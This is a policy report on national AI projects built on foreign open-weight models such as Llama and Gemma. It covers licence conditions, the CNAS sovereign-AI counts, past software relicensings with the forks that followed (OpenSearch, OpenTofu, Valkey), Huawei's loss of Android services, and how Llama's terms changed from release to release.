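# National AI systems built on foreign open-weight models: dependence, licence changes and safeguards

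## What a country depends on when it builds on foreign open-weight models

Since 2023, dozens of governments have begun paying for their own AI systems, such as assistants for public services, translators for official papers, and models that write well in languages the big American products handle poorly. Training a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so many of these governments adapt a model that a foreign company has put online for anyone to download. The usual starting points are Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and the models of the French company Mistral. Once a government has the files on its own machines, the company cannot switch the model off. But the company still writes the licence and decides whether to release a successor. It also chose what the model was trained on, and it answers to its own government. Before they build, adopters have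 to work out how much power this gives the company.

The government downloads a model's *weights*, the numbers, usually billions of them, that the model uses to turn an input into an output. A developer can keep the weights private, rent out access to them, or publish them. A model is *open-weight* if anyone can download and run its weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment guided by more than 100 experts, distinguishes this term from "open source". Most developers who publish weights hold back the training data and training code, and some, including Meta, attach conditions that open-source software normally lacks.

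A *base model* is a published model that someone else builds on, and the result is a *derivative model*. One Greek example is Llama-Krikri-8B, which handles modern and ancient Greek. Roussis, Voukoutis and colleagues (2025) describe in *Krikri* how they trained Meta's Llama 3.1-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, extensively on Greek text and then taught it to follow instructions with a mix of human and synthetic examples. Here Meta is the *supplier*, and the Athena Research Center, where the team works, is the *adopter*.

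Weights normally come with a *licence*, which sets out what the adopter may do with them. Some suppliers use standard open-source licences such as Apache 2.0, which impose few conditions. Others write their own and add a *use policy*, a list of forbidden uses that binds the adopter as part of the licence. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) incorporates its use policy through a web link, and Google reserves the right, in the opening of its *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy*, to update that policy from time to time. *Safeguards* are technical measures meant to prevent harmful use. A supplier can train them into the weights, so that the model refuses to help with a weapon, or put them around the model, for instance as a filter that screens each question first. Only the safeguards trained into the weights automatically come with a download.

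### One ministry and its download

A country of ten million people outside the European Union, with its own language, might build its system on a Llama 4 model. Engineers at its digital ministry would download the model, accepting Meta's licence by using it, and copy the files to servers in the capital. They would then train it further on newspapers, statutes, parliamentary debates and schoolbooks, adjusting the weights until the model predicts the national language well. Finally, they would train it on several thousand sample questions and answers so that it behaves like an assistant.

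The telecom operator Kyivstar is financing and leading the adaptation of Google's Gemma to Ukrainian and will transfer the finished model to the Ukrainian state, according to Digital State's *Ukraine Moves Toward a Sovereign AI Model*. The initial training was to use Google's computers before moving to Ukrainian servers, according to StratNews Global's *Ukraine Develops National AI Model on Google’s Gemma Framework*.

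The imagined ministry ends up with a working model that runs without a network connection, and nobody can recall the files. Under the licence, it owns the modifications it made. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* confirms that the company has no access to inputs or outputs once a developer runs the weights independently, so Meta cannot see what officials type.

The ministry lacks nearly everything that produced the weights. It does not have the text Meta trained Llama on, so it cannot check what the text contains, or remove something and retrain. It also lacks the recipe, meaning the training code, the mix and order of the data, and the many settings that determine whether an expensive training run succeeds. And it has no claim on whatever Meta builds next. If Meta stops publishing, the ministry is left with a *frozen copy*, which keeps running as well as it did on the first day while other people's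 models improve. Users of open-source software in this position can often continue developing the last open version themselves, as a *fork*. The ministry has much less to build on because it has the weights but not the data or the recipe.

Engineers can inspect the weights of Gemma, the model Ukraine chose, but those billions of numbers reveal little about the documents used to train it. Governments sometimes talk as though open weights solved this problem. A Ukrainian statement published by the Tony Blair Institute argues for openness in defence, health care and government because "you need to see inside it; open source makes that possible", which is only partly true of Gemma.

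### Five channels of exposure

An adopter's *exposure* is the loss it can expect from later decisions by the supplier or a foreign government. The usual alternative to downloading a model is renting access to one, which means a ministry sends each question to the supplier's computers through an API (application programming interface) and gets an answer back. Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, judges reliance on foreign open models "significantly better" for middle powers than reliance on foreign proprietary ones, but warns that it may still be a dependence. The advantage varies a good deal across five channels of exposure: the terms on the version already held, the terms and availability of the next version, hosting and download sites, the laws of the supplier's state, and the behaviour trained into the weights.

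A country depends on the licence terms even for a model version it already holds. The Llama 4 licence is free of charge and has no end date, but Meta may terminate it for a breach, and the adopter must then delete the files. A government could breach it by using Llama to operate critical infrastructure, which the use policy forbids. Meta gives the example of a company that manages a city's electric grid. The policy also denies companies and individuals based in the EU any rights to the multimodal Llama models, which work with images as well as text. A government agency with a forbidden use in mind can write to Meta, which decides case by case. The licence also ends automatically if the adopter sues Meta on the ground that Llama infringes the adopter's intellectual property, which is awkward for a state whose national library or broadcaster owns copyrights.

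Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, which do not apply to Gemma 4, go further. They explicitly require the adopter to delete its derivative models as well on termination, and they reserve Google's right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise". Google would find that right hard to exercise on a server with no outside connection. Both suppliers send disputes to courts in California, whose judgments would be hard to enforce on a copy held by another country's ministry. The clauses probably constrain private firms that work with the ministry more, such as a telecom operator or a contractor with American customers.

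A country that rents access to a model through an API lacks this protection. Under Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*, Google logs even paying customers' prompts and responses for a limited period to detect violations, and a provider that finds a violation can close the account. The terms that apply to a model can depend on how a developer accesses it. According to a reply to Dawid_M in the Google developer forum thread *GEMMA API. Important question*, Google's API terms govern Gemma when a developer uses it through the API rather than downloading and hosting the weights.

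Downloading a model's weights does much less to secure access to the next version, because no supplier is obliged to release one. Meta's releases in 2026 show how quickly a government's plans can become outdated. In the spring, Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said that its new flagship, Muse Spark, was unsuitable for open release "in its current form" (Chavez, *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, 2026). In August, Meta released a much smaller related model, with 30 billion parameters, under Apache 2.0 (Hugging Face, *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer*, 2026). On 15 October, it released the weights of an 816-billion-parameter Muse Spark under a Muse Model License with "limited commercial terms" (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026).

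The ministry could instead move to another supplier's model. The *switching cost* is the money, time and quality lost in the move. The ministry can reuse its national-language text and sample questions, but it has to repeat the training and testing. A renter gets new versions with far less effort, but the provider sets the price and terms and may retire the old version. The ministry can keep running its old version for as long as it has compatible hardware.

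Dependence on hosting is the easiest to remove. Adopters download weights from the supplier's own site or from a platform such as Hugging Face, and either can take a model down. Meta, for example, no longer offers Llama 3.1 70B in its download flow and directs users to Llama 3.3 70B instead. A ministry that kept its own copy loses nothing when a model is taken down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that determined latecomers can often find a copy that someone else has stored.

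A ministry that runs its model on a foreign company's cloud can still be cut off. Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026), in *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, note that Microsoft and Amazon Web Services have promised to contest any order to suspend their European services. They read such promises as an admission that "sovereign" cloud controls leave customers exposed to US jurisdiction. API customers often get both the model and its hosting from the same firm, so they can lose both through a single decision.

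The government of the supplier's country can affect adopters abroad through its data and trade laws. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, which Chatham House names as a source of anxiety among middle powers, American authorities can compel companies with headquarters in the United States to hand over data. This can include prompts that a ministry sends to a model rented from an American company, but the company does not hold prompts that stay on the ministry's own servers. Trade law is harder to avoid. The Llama 4 licence requires adopters to comply with applicable trade rules, so a new American export restriction could in principle put an adopter in breach even if the licence did not change.

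When Washington blocked access to an Anthropic model in June 2026, the main reaction abroad was alarm at a "kill switch", according to *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, Stanford's memo from a workshop held with the Carnegie Endowment. Washington can't switch off weights that have already been downloaded, but an order could still block the next release or the supply of chips to run it. Nvidia supplies the processors for 45 percent of the government-backed computing projects counted in *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. US controls on Nvidia chips long delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer, according to Meinhardt and colleagues. So the ministry's "own servers" also depend on foreign suppliers, at a different layer of its *national AI stack* (the chips, data centres, models, data and applications on which a country's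 important uses of AI run).

The supplier of an open-weight model makes many decisions about its behaviour before anyone downloads it. Which requests the model refuses and how it describes a disputed border depend partly on choices made in a training process the adopting ministry never saw. Further training can change some of this behaviour, but may leave untouched other behaviour that nobody thought to test. Derivative models inherit flaws from their base model, including vulnerabilities to attack, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The provider of a rented model can roll out a fix to every customer at once. Meta or Google can publish corrected weights for an open model but cannot make adopters switch to them, and an adopter that has trained the old weights further would have to repeat that work on the new ones to benefit.

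An adopter that holds the weights can correct behaviour it dislikes without asking anyone. It can also remove safeguards, which is far easier with open weights than with a closed model. Meta gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training because of the particular risks of open release. An adopter that rents access to a closed model is less able to make either change, and the provider can alter the model's behaviour from one day to the next.

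### How common the dependence is

The most useful count is the Sovereign AI Index, which CNAS launched in April 2026. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, by Chavez, one of the Index's three compilers, breaks down its data to January 2026. The data cover 139 government-backed projects in 56 jurisdictions, including 50 language-model projects. Forty of the 50 disclosed how they were building: 17 from scratch, 19 on an existing open-weight base, and 4 both ways. Several of the 23 projects that used a base model used more than one, for a total of 36 reported base-model instances.

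| Base model family | Supplier | Instances, of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | Meta (United States) | 14 |
| Mistral and Mixtral | Mistral (France) | 7 |
| Gemma | Google (United States) | 6 |
| Qwen | Alibaba (China) | 5 |
| Whisper, for speech recognition | OpenAI (United States) | 3 |

These add up to 35, and Chavez does not name the remaining instance. American firms account for nearly two-thirds of the total. Besides Greece's Krikri, the Llama derivatives include Saudi Arabia's ALLaM, Taiwan's TAIDE and Chile's Latam-GPT. Use of the Qwen family was growing. It appeared in a single project before 2025, then in one new project every quarter of that year, including a flagship reasoning model in the United Arab Emirates, a close partner of the United States.

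CNAS's August update, *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), counts 184 projects in 67 countries, with data to the middle of the year. Three-fifths of the foreign base models are American, Mistral and Gemma tie for second place behind Llama, and Chinese models now appear in six countries. Llama's count is still 14, as it was in January, though tracked model projects have grown to about 63, of which 25 disclose a base model. Either new projects are avoiding Llama or they are not disclosing that they use it, and the published totals are not enough to tell which.

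Training from scratch is becoming more common, which CNAS attributes to fear of being cut off from foreign providers. In its August article, CNAS puts such models at about 40 percent of all model projects, but its interactive page lists 21, which would be a third of 63 projects. All of them are far behind the frontier. About two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters, while Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion. Models trained from scratch can still be good enough for a narrow job. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Switzerland's from-scratch model, Apertus, and the adapted version translates confidential documents better than Meta's Llama Scout.

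The methodology for CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) excludes the United States and China, private projects without state backing, and model projects whose disclosed public funding is below $250,000. It also excludes governments that mainly buy off-the-shelf access through an API, even when the vendor has fine-tuned the model for them. This last exclusion matters most for measuring dependence, because a country that buys only this kind of access does not appear in the Index. The Index does include announced projects that may never produce a model, and it counts a small research effort and a nationwide service as one project each.

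### What governments mean by AI sovereignty

Governments use "sovereignty" for several goals. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, trace two older meanings from internet policy. In China the word has meant state control over information and foreign firms, while in Europe it has covered choice and agency for society as a whole. They define AI sovereignty as a spectrum of strategies that increase a country's capacity to make independent decisions about AI. They consider self-sufficiency across the whole stack infeasible for almost any country and recommend "managed interdependence", which means mapping dependencies layer by layer, spreading them over several suppliers, and insisting on systems that can move between suppliers. (Google and Meta donate to both think tanks behind the work, Brookings and the Centre for European Policy Studies.) The Stanford memo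 uses the term "AI agency" instead, meaning a country's ability to carry out choices in line with its interests.

Vendors also talk about sovereignty. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, was telling audiences in 2023 that every country needs to build sovereign AI, for which Nvidia sells the equipment. Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that the big American companies' sovereignty products often change the form of dependence on those companies without removing it.

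For models, CNAS reports a narrower understanding among most countries, namely the ability to run, modify and govern a model at home without depending on a foreign firm's API or licensing terms. The imagined ministry does not need a foreign API, but it runs Llama 4 under Meta's licence, where a critical-infrastructure clause determines whether it may connect the model to its own power grid. It would come much closer to meeting this standard with a base model under Apache 2.0.

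## Open-source software that changed its terms, and the forks that followed

Apache 2.0 gives the adopter of a base model more freedom than Meta's own licence does, but only for the version already downloaded, because the supplier can release the next version on other terms. Software companies have done this for years, sometimes with projects under Apache 2.0, so there is a record of what happened to their users. Foster (2024), in *The New Dynamics of Open Source*, counts about 18 projects since 2018 whose owners replaced an open-source licence with a more restrictive one. Foster runs data science at CHAOSS, a group that measures the health of open-source communities, and uses "open source" as the Open Source Initiative defines it, which excludes licences that forbid particular uses or users.

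### How one company can change everyone's terms

Copyright in a piece of code belongs to whoever wrote it, or to the writer's employer. The owner can offer the same code under several licences and can stop offering any of them, so a company whose staff wrote an entire program needs nobody's consent to relicense it. Outside contributors own the lines they add, so many companies ask them to sign a contributor licence agreement (CLA) before accepting their code. *HashiCorp, Terraform, and OpenTF* (Edge, 2023) quotes the CLA used by HashiCorp, an American maker of cloud-management tools. Contributors gave the company a perpetual, irrevocable right to sublicense their work, which in Edge's reading lets HashiCorp set any terms it wants. The 1,573 contributors to the search engine Elasticsearch also let the company behind it, Elastic, distribute their work without restriction, though they kept their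 copyright, according to a developer quoted by InfoQ (2021).

The Linux kernel has no contributor licence agreement (CLA). Tens of thousands of people and firms own parts of it, and Edge considers changing its licence effectively impossible because nobody could get permission from all of them. Permissive licences such as BSD and Apache 2.0 offer less protection against a change of terms, even without a CLA, because they let anyone, including the company that runs the project, put the code into a product with stricter terms as long as the original notices stay in place.

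Some companies have changed their licences after promising not to. Elastic wrote in 2018 that it had not changed the licence of its Apache code "and we never will", then added a footnote in 2021 saying that circumstances had changed. Redis, the database company, also promised in 2018 that its core would stay under BSD, and dropped BSD six years later. Edge points out that even a sincere commitment might not survive a change of ownership. HashiCorp, for example, changed owners when IBM bought it.

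Relicensing affects only new versions, because copies already released keep the open-source licence they came with. Apache 2.0, for example, grants a perpetual and irrevocable copyright licence. When Elastic changed its terms, Amazon Web Services (AWS) was running 18 older versions of Elasticsearch for its customers and could keep running all of them. But old software needs fixes, and Elastic applied the new licence to every branch it still maintained, so later fixes to older versions would also come under the new terms. HashiCorp told competing vendors that they could no longer use its future releases, bug fixes or security patches. Under HashiCorp's licence, each release becomes open source again after four years, but by then a competitor would be selling software that lacked four years of fixes.

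Anyone unhappy with the new terms can fork the last open version. The fork's developers get the source code and the right to change and sell it. Because programmers work by editing source code, they can continue development, which is much harder with a model's weights alone. They don't get the original company's staff, any proprietary code it shipped alongside the open part, or the name, which is usually a trademark. In *Introducing OpenSearch*, AWS reported "substantial work" to remove Elastic's commercial features, code and branding from its fork, and warned that the result was not yet fit for production use.

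### Three companies and three forks

Foster compared three relicensed projects with their forks. For each project, Foster collected commits (recorded changes to the code) from GitHub for fixed periods before and after the licence change. Foster then identified contributors' employers from profiles and email addresses or, where those failed, from LinkedIn and conversations with people in the projects. Because this was slow, Foster looked up only people with at least ten commits in the larger projects or five in the smaller ones. Commits leave out planning, support and documentation, but they show fairly well who did the programming.

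| | Elasticsearch | Terraform | Redis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old licence | Apache 2.0 | Mozilla Public License 2.0 | BSD 3-clause |
| New licence | Server Side Public License or Elastic License | Business Source License 1.1 | Redis Source Available License or Server Side Public License |
| Date of change | 3 February 2021 | 10 August 2023 | 20 March 2024 |
| Fork | OpenSearch | OpenTofu | Valkey |
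| Fork launched | 12 April 2021 | 5 September 2023 | 28 March 2024 |
| Days between | 68 | 26 | 8 |
| Open licence again? | Yes, as an option, announced August 2024 | No | Yes, as an option, May 2025 |

**Elasticsearch.** Companies use Elasticsearch to search large collections of text and computer logs. In January 2021, its developer, Elastic, announced in *Doubling down on open, Part II* that it would offer the program under the Server Side Public License (SSPL), which the database company MongoDB had written. Elastic said it wanted to stop cloud providers from selling the program as a service without contributing back. The SSPL lets anyone use and modify the software, but a firm that offers it as a service must also publish the source code of its own management systems, which no large cloud company is likely to do. Ordinary users could carry on as before.

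The cloud provider Elastic had in mind was AWS. In a follow-up post, *Amazon*, Elastic complained that AWS had breached its trademark by selling an "Amazon Elasticsearch Service" since 2015, and that Amazon's technology chief had wrongly called the service a collaboration. About a week after the first announcement, AWS replied in *Stepping up for a truly open source Elasticsearch* that it had been sending its improvements back to Elastic, that Elastic simply wanted to lock out rivals, and that AWS would maintain a fork itself.

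AWS had a search business to protect and paid for most of the work on OpenSearch. It published an early version in April and a production-ready one that summer, with help from smaller firms that also sold search services. Nine people who had contributed to Elasticsearch in the year before the licence change later worked on OpenSearch. Five were Amazon employees, one of whom had left Elastic for Amazon a few months before the change. These contributors brought some knowledge of the code to the fork, though Elastic's staff had written about 96 percent of the lines added that year.

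Seven Amazon employees wrote 80 percent of the lines added to OpenSearch in its first year. By 2023–24, Amazon had 40 regular contributors and their share had fallen to 63 percent. Only six outsiders made ten or more commits, and one of them, at the Finnish company Aiven, wrote about three-quarters of that group's lines. In September 2024 AWS handed the project to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts projects shared by competing companies. Linux Foundation (2024) put downloads at more than 700 million at the time. A year later, the OpenSearch Software Foundation reported over a billion downloads and more than 400 contributing organisations, and Techzine has since reported 1.4 billion downloads. Download counts for this kind of software exaggerate the number of users because automated systems fetch the same package repeatedly, but they do show that the fork is heavily used.

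Elastic began offering an open-source licence again in 2024. It added the AGPL, which requires anyone who runs a modified version as an online service to give users the modified source, and kept the two restrictive licences as alternatives. Elastic says that the 2021 change "worked", that it knew a fork would follow, and that most of the confusion in the market went away once Amazon had a product with a different name. That is plausible, but the change also gave Elastic a lasting competitor built from its own code, OpenSearch, which did not merge back into Elasticsearch after Elastic added the AGPL.

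**Terraform.** Engineers use HashiCorp's Terraform to set up servers and networks on a cloud provider's machines by describing them in text files. HashiCorp changed the licence of all its products in August 2023. The new terms allow commercial use except in products that compete with HashiCorp's own. Companies are explicitly allowed to run Terraform internally, but HashiCorp's *Business Source License* refers users to an online FAQ for "binding interpretive guidance", much as the Llama licence refers them to a use policy on Meta's website. Users who opposed the change organised as OpenTofu and asked what would happen if HashiCorp launched new products or changed its mind about what "competitive" meant. In either case, a firm that had complied with the licence could find itself in breach without changing what it did.

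The firms most directly threatened sold services built around Terraform. Four of them, env0, Harness, Scalr and Spacelift, pledged the equivalent of 18 full-time engineers, according to Open Source Watch. The group first asked HashiCorp to reverse its decision and began work on a fork in case it refused. After two weeks without an answer, OpenTofu announced the fork, which already had more than ten engineers working on it. The code was public on 5 September, and the project joined the Linux Foundation that month with a commitment of at least 18 developers for five years. OpenTofu scheduled its first stable release for 10 January 2024, five months after HashiCorp's announcement.

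None of the people who made five or more commits to OpenTofu in its first year had contributed to Terraform before, so they had to learn the code from scratch. Linux Foundation (2023) counted pledges from more than 140 organisations and 600 individuals, but the regular contributors in the first year were 31 people at 11 organisations. Twenty-two of the 31 worked for the four firms that had pledged engineers, and the ten who worked for Spacelift wrote 55 percent of the added lines.

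Terraform received very little outside help before HashiCorp changed the licence, so losing it made little difference. In the year before the change, two outsiders passed Foster's threshold, and together they added 84 lines, while HashiCorp's employees added more than 200,000. Employees made 971 commits that year and 1,620 the year after.

OpenTofu nonetheless had nearly 10 million downloads from GitHub by July 2025, and its developers thought the true total was well past 20 million, according to InfoQ (2025). The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), the part of the Linux Foundation that looks after cloud software, accepted it in April 2025 at "Sandbox" level, the lowest of three grades, according to CNCF's *OpenTofu*. The project was still publishing fixes in November 2026. Terraform has stayed under the Business Source License, with IBM as the licensor since February 2025, according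 to Spacelift's *Terraform License Change (BUSL/BSL)*.

**Redis.** Websites use Redis to keep data they need constantly, such as login sessions, in fast memory. The company had put restrictive terms on its add-on modules in 2018 and revised them in 2022, according to the law firm Goodwin (2024), but had left the core under the BSD licence. In March 2024 Redis (2024) announced that version 7.4 and all later versions would come under either of two restrictive licences, the SSPL or one that forbids offering the program's functions to third parties as a service. A spokesman told ITPro, in *Redis insists license changes were the “only way to compete with Amazon and Google”*, that Amazon and Google made money from the software "without giving much back". He compared the new terms to Meta's Llama licence, which he said was open to everyone except companies like Google and Amazon.

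Foster's data make the complaint look one-sided. In the year before the licence change, 12 people outside the company made 54 percent of all commits to Redis, while six Redis employees made 28 percent. Employees added far more lines of code, but a few very large changes inflated that figure. The outsiders worked for firms such as Amazon, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and Ericsson. After the change they stopped contributing, except for a few who seem to have finished work in progress. In the next six months, nobody outside the company made five or more commits.

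Most of the contributors who left Redis moved to Valkey, a fork set up within eight days of Redis announcing its licence change. Their employers kept paying them to do similar work there. Of the 29 people at 10 organisations who contributed regularly in Valkey's first six months, 18 had worked on Redis before and 13 worked for Amazon. By the end of its first year, Valkey had 52 regular contributors at 13 companies, 22 of them former Redis contributors, according to Foster (2026), in *Power Dynamics, Rug Pulls, and Other Corporate Impacts on OSS Sustainability*.

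Redis added the AGPL as another licence option on 1 May 2025, a little over 13 months after dropping BSD. It is harder to establish how many users Redis had lost by then than how many programmers. As a rough proxy for use, Foster tracks how many people bookmark or copy each project on GitHub. By that measure, people use both the originals and the forks, but the relicensed projects have lost some users, and lost more where the fork started in a foundation, as OpenTofu and Valkey did.

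### Did relicensing pay?

If changing the licence reliably made companies richer, users of any company-owned project should expect a licence change eventually. RedMonk (2024), a software-industry analyst firm, looked for an effect at four listed companies: MongoDB, Elastic, HashiCorp and Confluent, which sells software for handling streams of data. It plotted revenue, market value and net income over time and marked the date of each licence change.

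Revenue kept rising at about the same rate after the licence change. Market value followed no pattern, rising enormously at MongoDB and moderately at Elastic but falling at HashiCorp. Confluent had relicensed before it went public, so it allows no before-and-after comparison. None of the four was profitable at the time.

Four companies are too few to settle the question, and RedMonk acknowledges that it cannot know how they would have done under their old licences. A company that stopped a decline by relicensing would look, on these charts, like one where relicensing had no effect. RedMonk also discloses that three of the four were its clients. Still, the charts show no sign of the jump in revenue that investors presumably hoped for, and two of the three companies in Foster's study later offered an open licence again.

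### The relicensings nobody remembers

OpenSearch, OpenTofu and Valkey are well known because they succeeded, and Foster chose them for the same reason, to study how forks develop. Among the other relicensings since 2018, Foster found only two more lasting forks, both of which resulted from decisions already in the sample. Elastic relicensed its charting tool Kibana along with Elasticsearch, and Amazon forked both. HashiCorp relicensed Vault, which stores passwords and keys, on the same day as Terraform, and a fork called OpenBao followed. By late 2024, about 18 relicensed projects had produced five lasting forks, all resulting from decisions by three companies.

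MongoDB is the most important case in which no fork followed. In 2018 it moved its database from the AGPL to the SSPL, a licence it had written for the purpose, and began the recent run of relicensings. The company's value then rose sharply. Cloud companies may have had little to gain from a fork, because the last open version was under the AGPL, which would have obliged them to publish their changes. AWS instead released a separate database, DocumentDB, that accepts the same commands. HashiCorp's announcement lists other companies that had adopted similar licences, including Couchbase, Cockroach Labs and Sentry, and none of the lasting forks Foster identifies is of their software.

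*Before and After the Switch* (Lumbard, Afzali and Link, 2026), which includes two of these quieter cases, compared contributors in the year before and the year after relicensing at MongoDB, Confluent's Schema Registry, Kibana and Terraform. Activity mostly held steady or declined a little. The study found no mass exodus of important outside contributors, and the companies' own employees made most of the commits both before and after. The sample does not include Redis, where all the important outside contributors left. The two results are compatible, because a project that never had many outside contributors can lose only a few.

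When software has been relicensed, most users have usually stayed and accepted the new terms. The change often doesn't affect them. A ministry that used Elasticsearch or Terraform on its own servers could have continued under all of these licences. A state-owned cloud company that sold hosted search to other public bodies would have had a problem, because this was what Elastic had set out to stop.

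Companies can also tighten their control over open-source software without changing its licence. Foster's 2026 update describes three examples. Perforce made the development and releases of Puppet, a tool for configuring servers, private, and users responded with a fork called OpenVox. Broadcom began charging for previously free, ready-to-run packages from its Bitnami business after it bought VMware. Buoyant, the sponsor of the networking tool Linkerd, put the stable releases behind a paywall but left the rest of the project open. In the last two cases, users had relied on the company to assemble and test the software as well as to write it.

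### Huawei and the Android code it was allowed to keep

A company that uses open-source software may also depend on services outside the code, and a government can cut these off. In May 2019 the US Department of Commerce put the Chinese company Huawei on its Entity List, which bars American firms from supplying a listed company without a licence. Huawei was then the world's second-largest smartphone maker, and its phones ran Google's Android. Android's core is open source and stayed available, since American export rules generally do not cover published code. But Google could no longer supply its own services for new models, including the Play Store, Gmail, Maps and the background software that many other companies' apps rely on for notifications and location.

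Huawei phones that Google had already approved kept working with its services. Losing those services on new phones hardly mattered to buyers in China, where they were not available anyway. In Europe, even a phone with good hardware was very hard to sell without the Play Store. Huawei had the source code, tens of thousands of engineers and more money than any of the firms behind OpenTofu, but a fork of Android could not solve that problem.

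Huawei built a replacement in stages. It unveiled its own operating system, HarmonyOS, in August 2019, at first for televisions, and brought it to phones in June 2021. The phone version still used open-source Android code and ran Android apps. Huawei did not release a public version without the Android code until October 2024, nearly five and a half years after the listing, and developers had to rewrite their apps for it. When Huawei introduced HarmonyOS for personal computers in 2025, it said that more than 10,000 engineers had worked on that version over five years, compared with the 18 engineers OpenTofu's backers had promised.

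Huawei lost most of its phone business abroad. It had sold roughly one in five smartphones in Europe before the listing, but by 2022 it was no longer among the five biggest sellers there. The market-research firm Counterpoint put HarmonyOS at 17 percent of smartphone sales in China in early 2024, ahead of Apple's iOS, but at about 4 percent worldwide.

Google's absence explains only part of this. In 2020 the US government also cut Huawei off from advanced chips made with American technology, and late that year Huawei sold its cheaper phone brand, Honor. Sales collapsed in 2021 partly because Huawei could not get enough processors. The effect of the first restrictions is easier to see in 2019, before the chip rules tightened. Huawei's deputy chairman, Eric Xu, expected the restrictions to cost the phone business more than $10 billion in revenue that year.

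### When a fork works

Five lasting forks, resulting from decisions by three companies, are too few to show how much each condition contributes. The cases do suggest which conditions a fork does not need.

A fork can survive without the original programmers. Older forks that succeeded, such as LibreOffice from OpenOffice and MariaDB from MySQL, usually had people from the original project behind them, as did Valkey. OpenTofu had nobody from the original project among its regular contributors, and it is still active three years later. Experienced people mainly save time. Valkey launched in eight days with many of the people who had been writing Redis, while OpenTofu took about five months to reach a stable release.

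A neutral foundation also seems helpful but not essential, since Amazon ran OpenSearch alone for more than three years. Foster found that contributors came from a wider mix of employers in the two forks that began at the Linux Foundation. Foster expects such a mix to make a project more durable, because one company's change of plan can then do less damage. Foundations also make another licence change less likely. Projects can reduce that risk too by not collecting the rights that make relicensing easy, and AWS chose not to ask OpenSearch contributors for a contributor licence agreement (CLA).

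Corporate funding seems much closer to essential. Each of the three forks was backed by companies that would have lost business without the fork, and they assigned employees to it within weeks. One very large company was enough to sustain the Elasticsearch fork. OpenTofu estimated that tens of thousands of businesses used Terraform, but four firms supplied most of the regular contributors. Users who dislike a new licence but can keep working under it have little reason to pay engineers for years to maintain a fork, which is probably why so many relicensings produced none.

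The fork also has to be easy to move to. OpenTofu kept Terraform's language and commands, and AWS promised that customers could use OpenSearch without changing their applications. Users could switch without rewriting their own work, and the forks' developers could concentrate on maintaining code that already ran. Huawei could offer Android users much the same operating system, but not the Google services their apps relied on. Its fork became a full replacement only after Huawei had built or attracted substitutes for almost everything around the code, and by then the company had lost most of its foreign customers.

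## Llama and Qwen: new terms with each release

Meta has written a new licence for nearly every Llama model, so it has never needed to withdraw an open licence that users relied on, as Elastic, HashiCorp and Redis did. The Llama 3.1 agreement covers only that version, so a government that builds on it knows what it may do with Llama 3.1 but not what terms will apply to the next release. Alibaba has taken much the same approach with Qwen, although its terms have mostly become looser.

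### Llama's terms from 2023 to 2025

| Release | Date | Main change | Who was bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | February 2023 | Non-commercial research only, on application | Everyone who received the weights |
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | Commercial use allowed, with a user threshold, a use policy and a ban on training other models on its outputs | Users of Llama 2 and makers of derivatives |
| Llama 3 | April 2024 | Names of derivative models must begin with "Llama 3" | Makers of Llama 3 derivatives |
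| Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | Outputs may train other models, whose names must then begin with "Llama" | Makers of derivatives, and anyone who trains a model on Llama 3.1's outputs |
| Llama 3.2 | September 2024 | No rights in multimodal models for people and companies based in the EU | EU developers, but not end users |
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | Same exclusion, in a family where every model is multimodal | EU developers, but not end users |

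Meta gave the first Llama to researchers who applied for it, under a licence that ruled out commercial use. Someone leaked the weights within about a week, but people who downloaded the leaked copy had no right to use it. Because of the licence, the academic developers of Vicuna, an early chatbot trained from Llama, published only the differences between its weights and Meta's, so users had to get the originals from Meta and add the two together. A government could study Llama 1 but had no right to run a public service on it.

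Llama 2 made national projects possible because its licence allowed free commercial use. Meta has kept most of the clauses in every Llama licence since, including the use policy and the power to terminate for breach. Under the best-known clause, a company needed separate permission from Meta if its products had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model. ConductAtlas' *700 Million MAU Threshold for Separate License* rates this clause as high severity, which is right for Meta's largest rivals, but it affects hardly any national projects. The threshold applies only at each version's release, so a firm that passes 700 million users later keeps its rights to the version it has, but would need permission for the next one if it were still above the threshold when Meta released it.

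The rule on outputs affected far more people. Developers often have a large model write practice questions and answers for a smaller one. The licences for Llama 2 and Llama 3 forbade this unless the smaller model was derived from the same Llama version. Read literally, they even barred a team from using Llama 2's answers to train a derivative of Llama 3. Meta dropped the ban with Llama 3.1 and asked instead that any published model trained on the outputs carry "Llama" at the start of its name. The change did not cover outputs from earlier versions, so a team with Llama 3 answers had to generate them again with the newer model to escape the old rule.

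Some licence writers would go further than Meta. In *Output derivatives clause*, a post to the Open Source Initiative's licence-review list, the drafter of the MG-BY-SA licence proposed that models trained on another model's outputs should stay under the original model's licence. The drafter accepted that this does not fit the Open Source Definition.

The naming duty has affected what national projects call their models. Taiwan's TAIDE team called its first model, built on Llama 2, TAIDE-LX-7B, but had to call its successor, built on Llama 3, Llama3-TAIDE-LX-8B. Greece's Llama-Krikri-8B has "Llama" in its name for the same reason. The duty costs nothing, but it is a little awkward for a state to promote a model as a sign of its independence when the name includes an American company's trademark.

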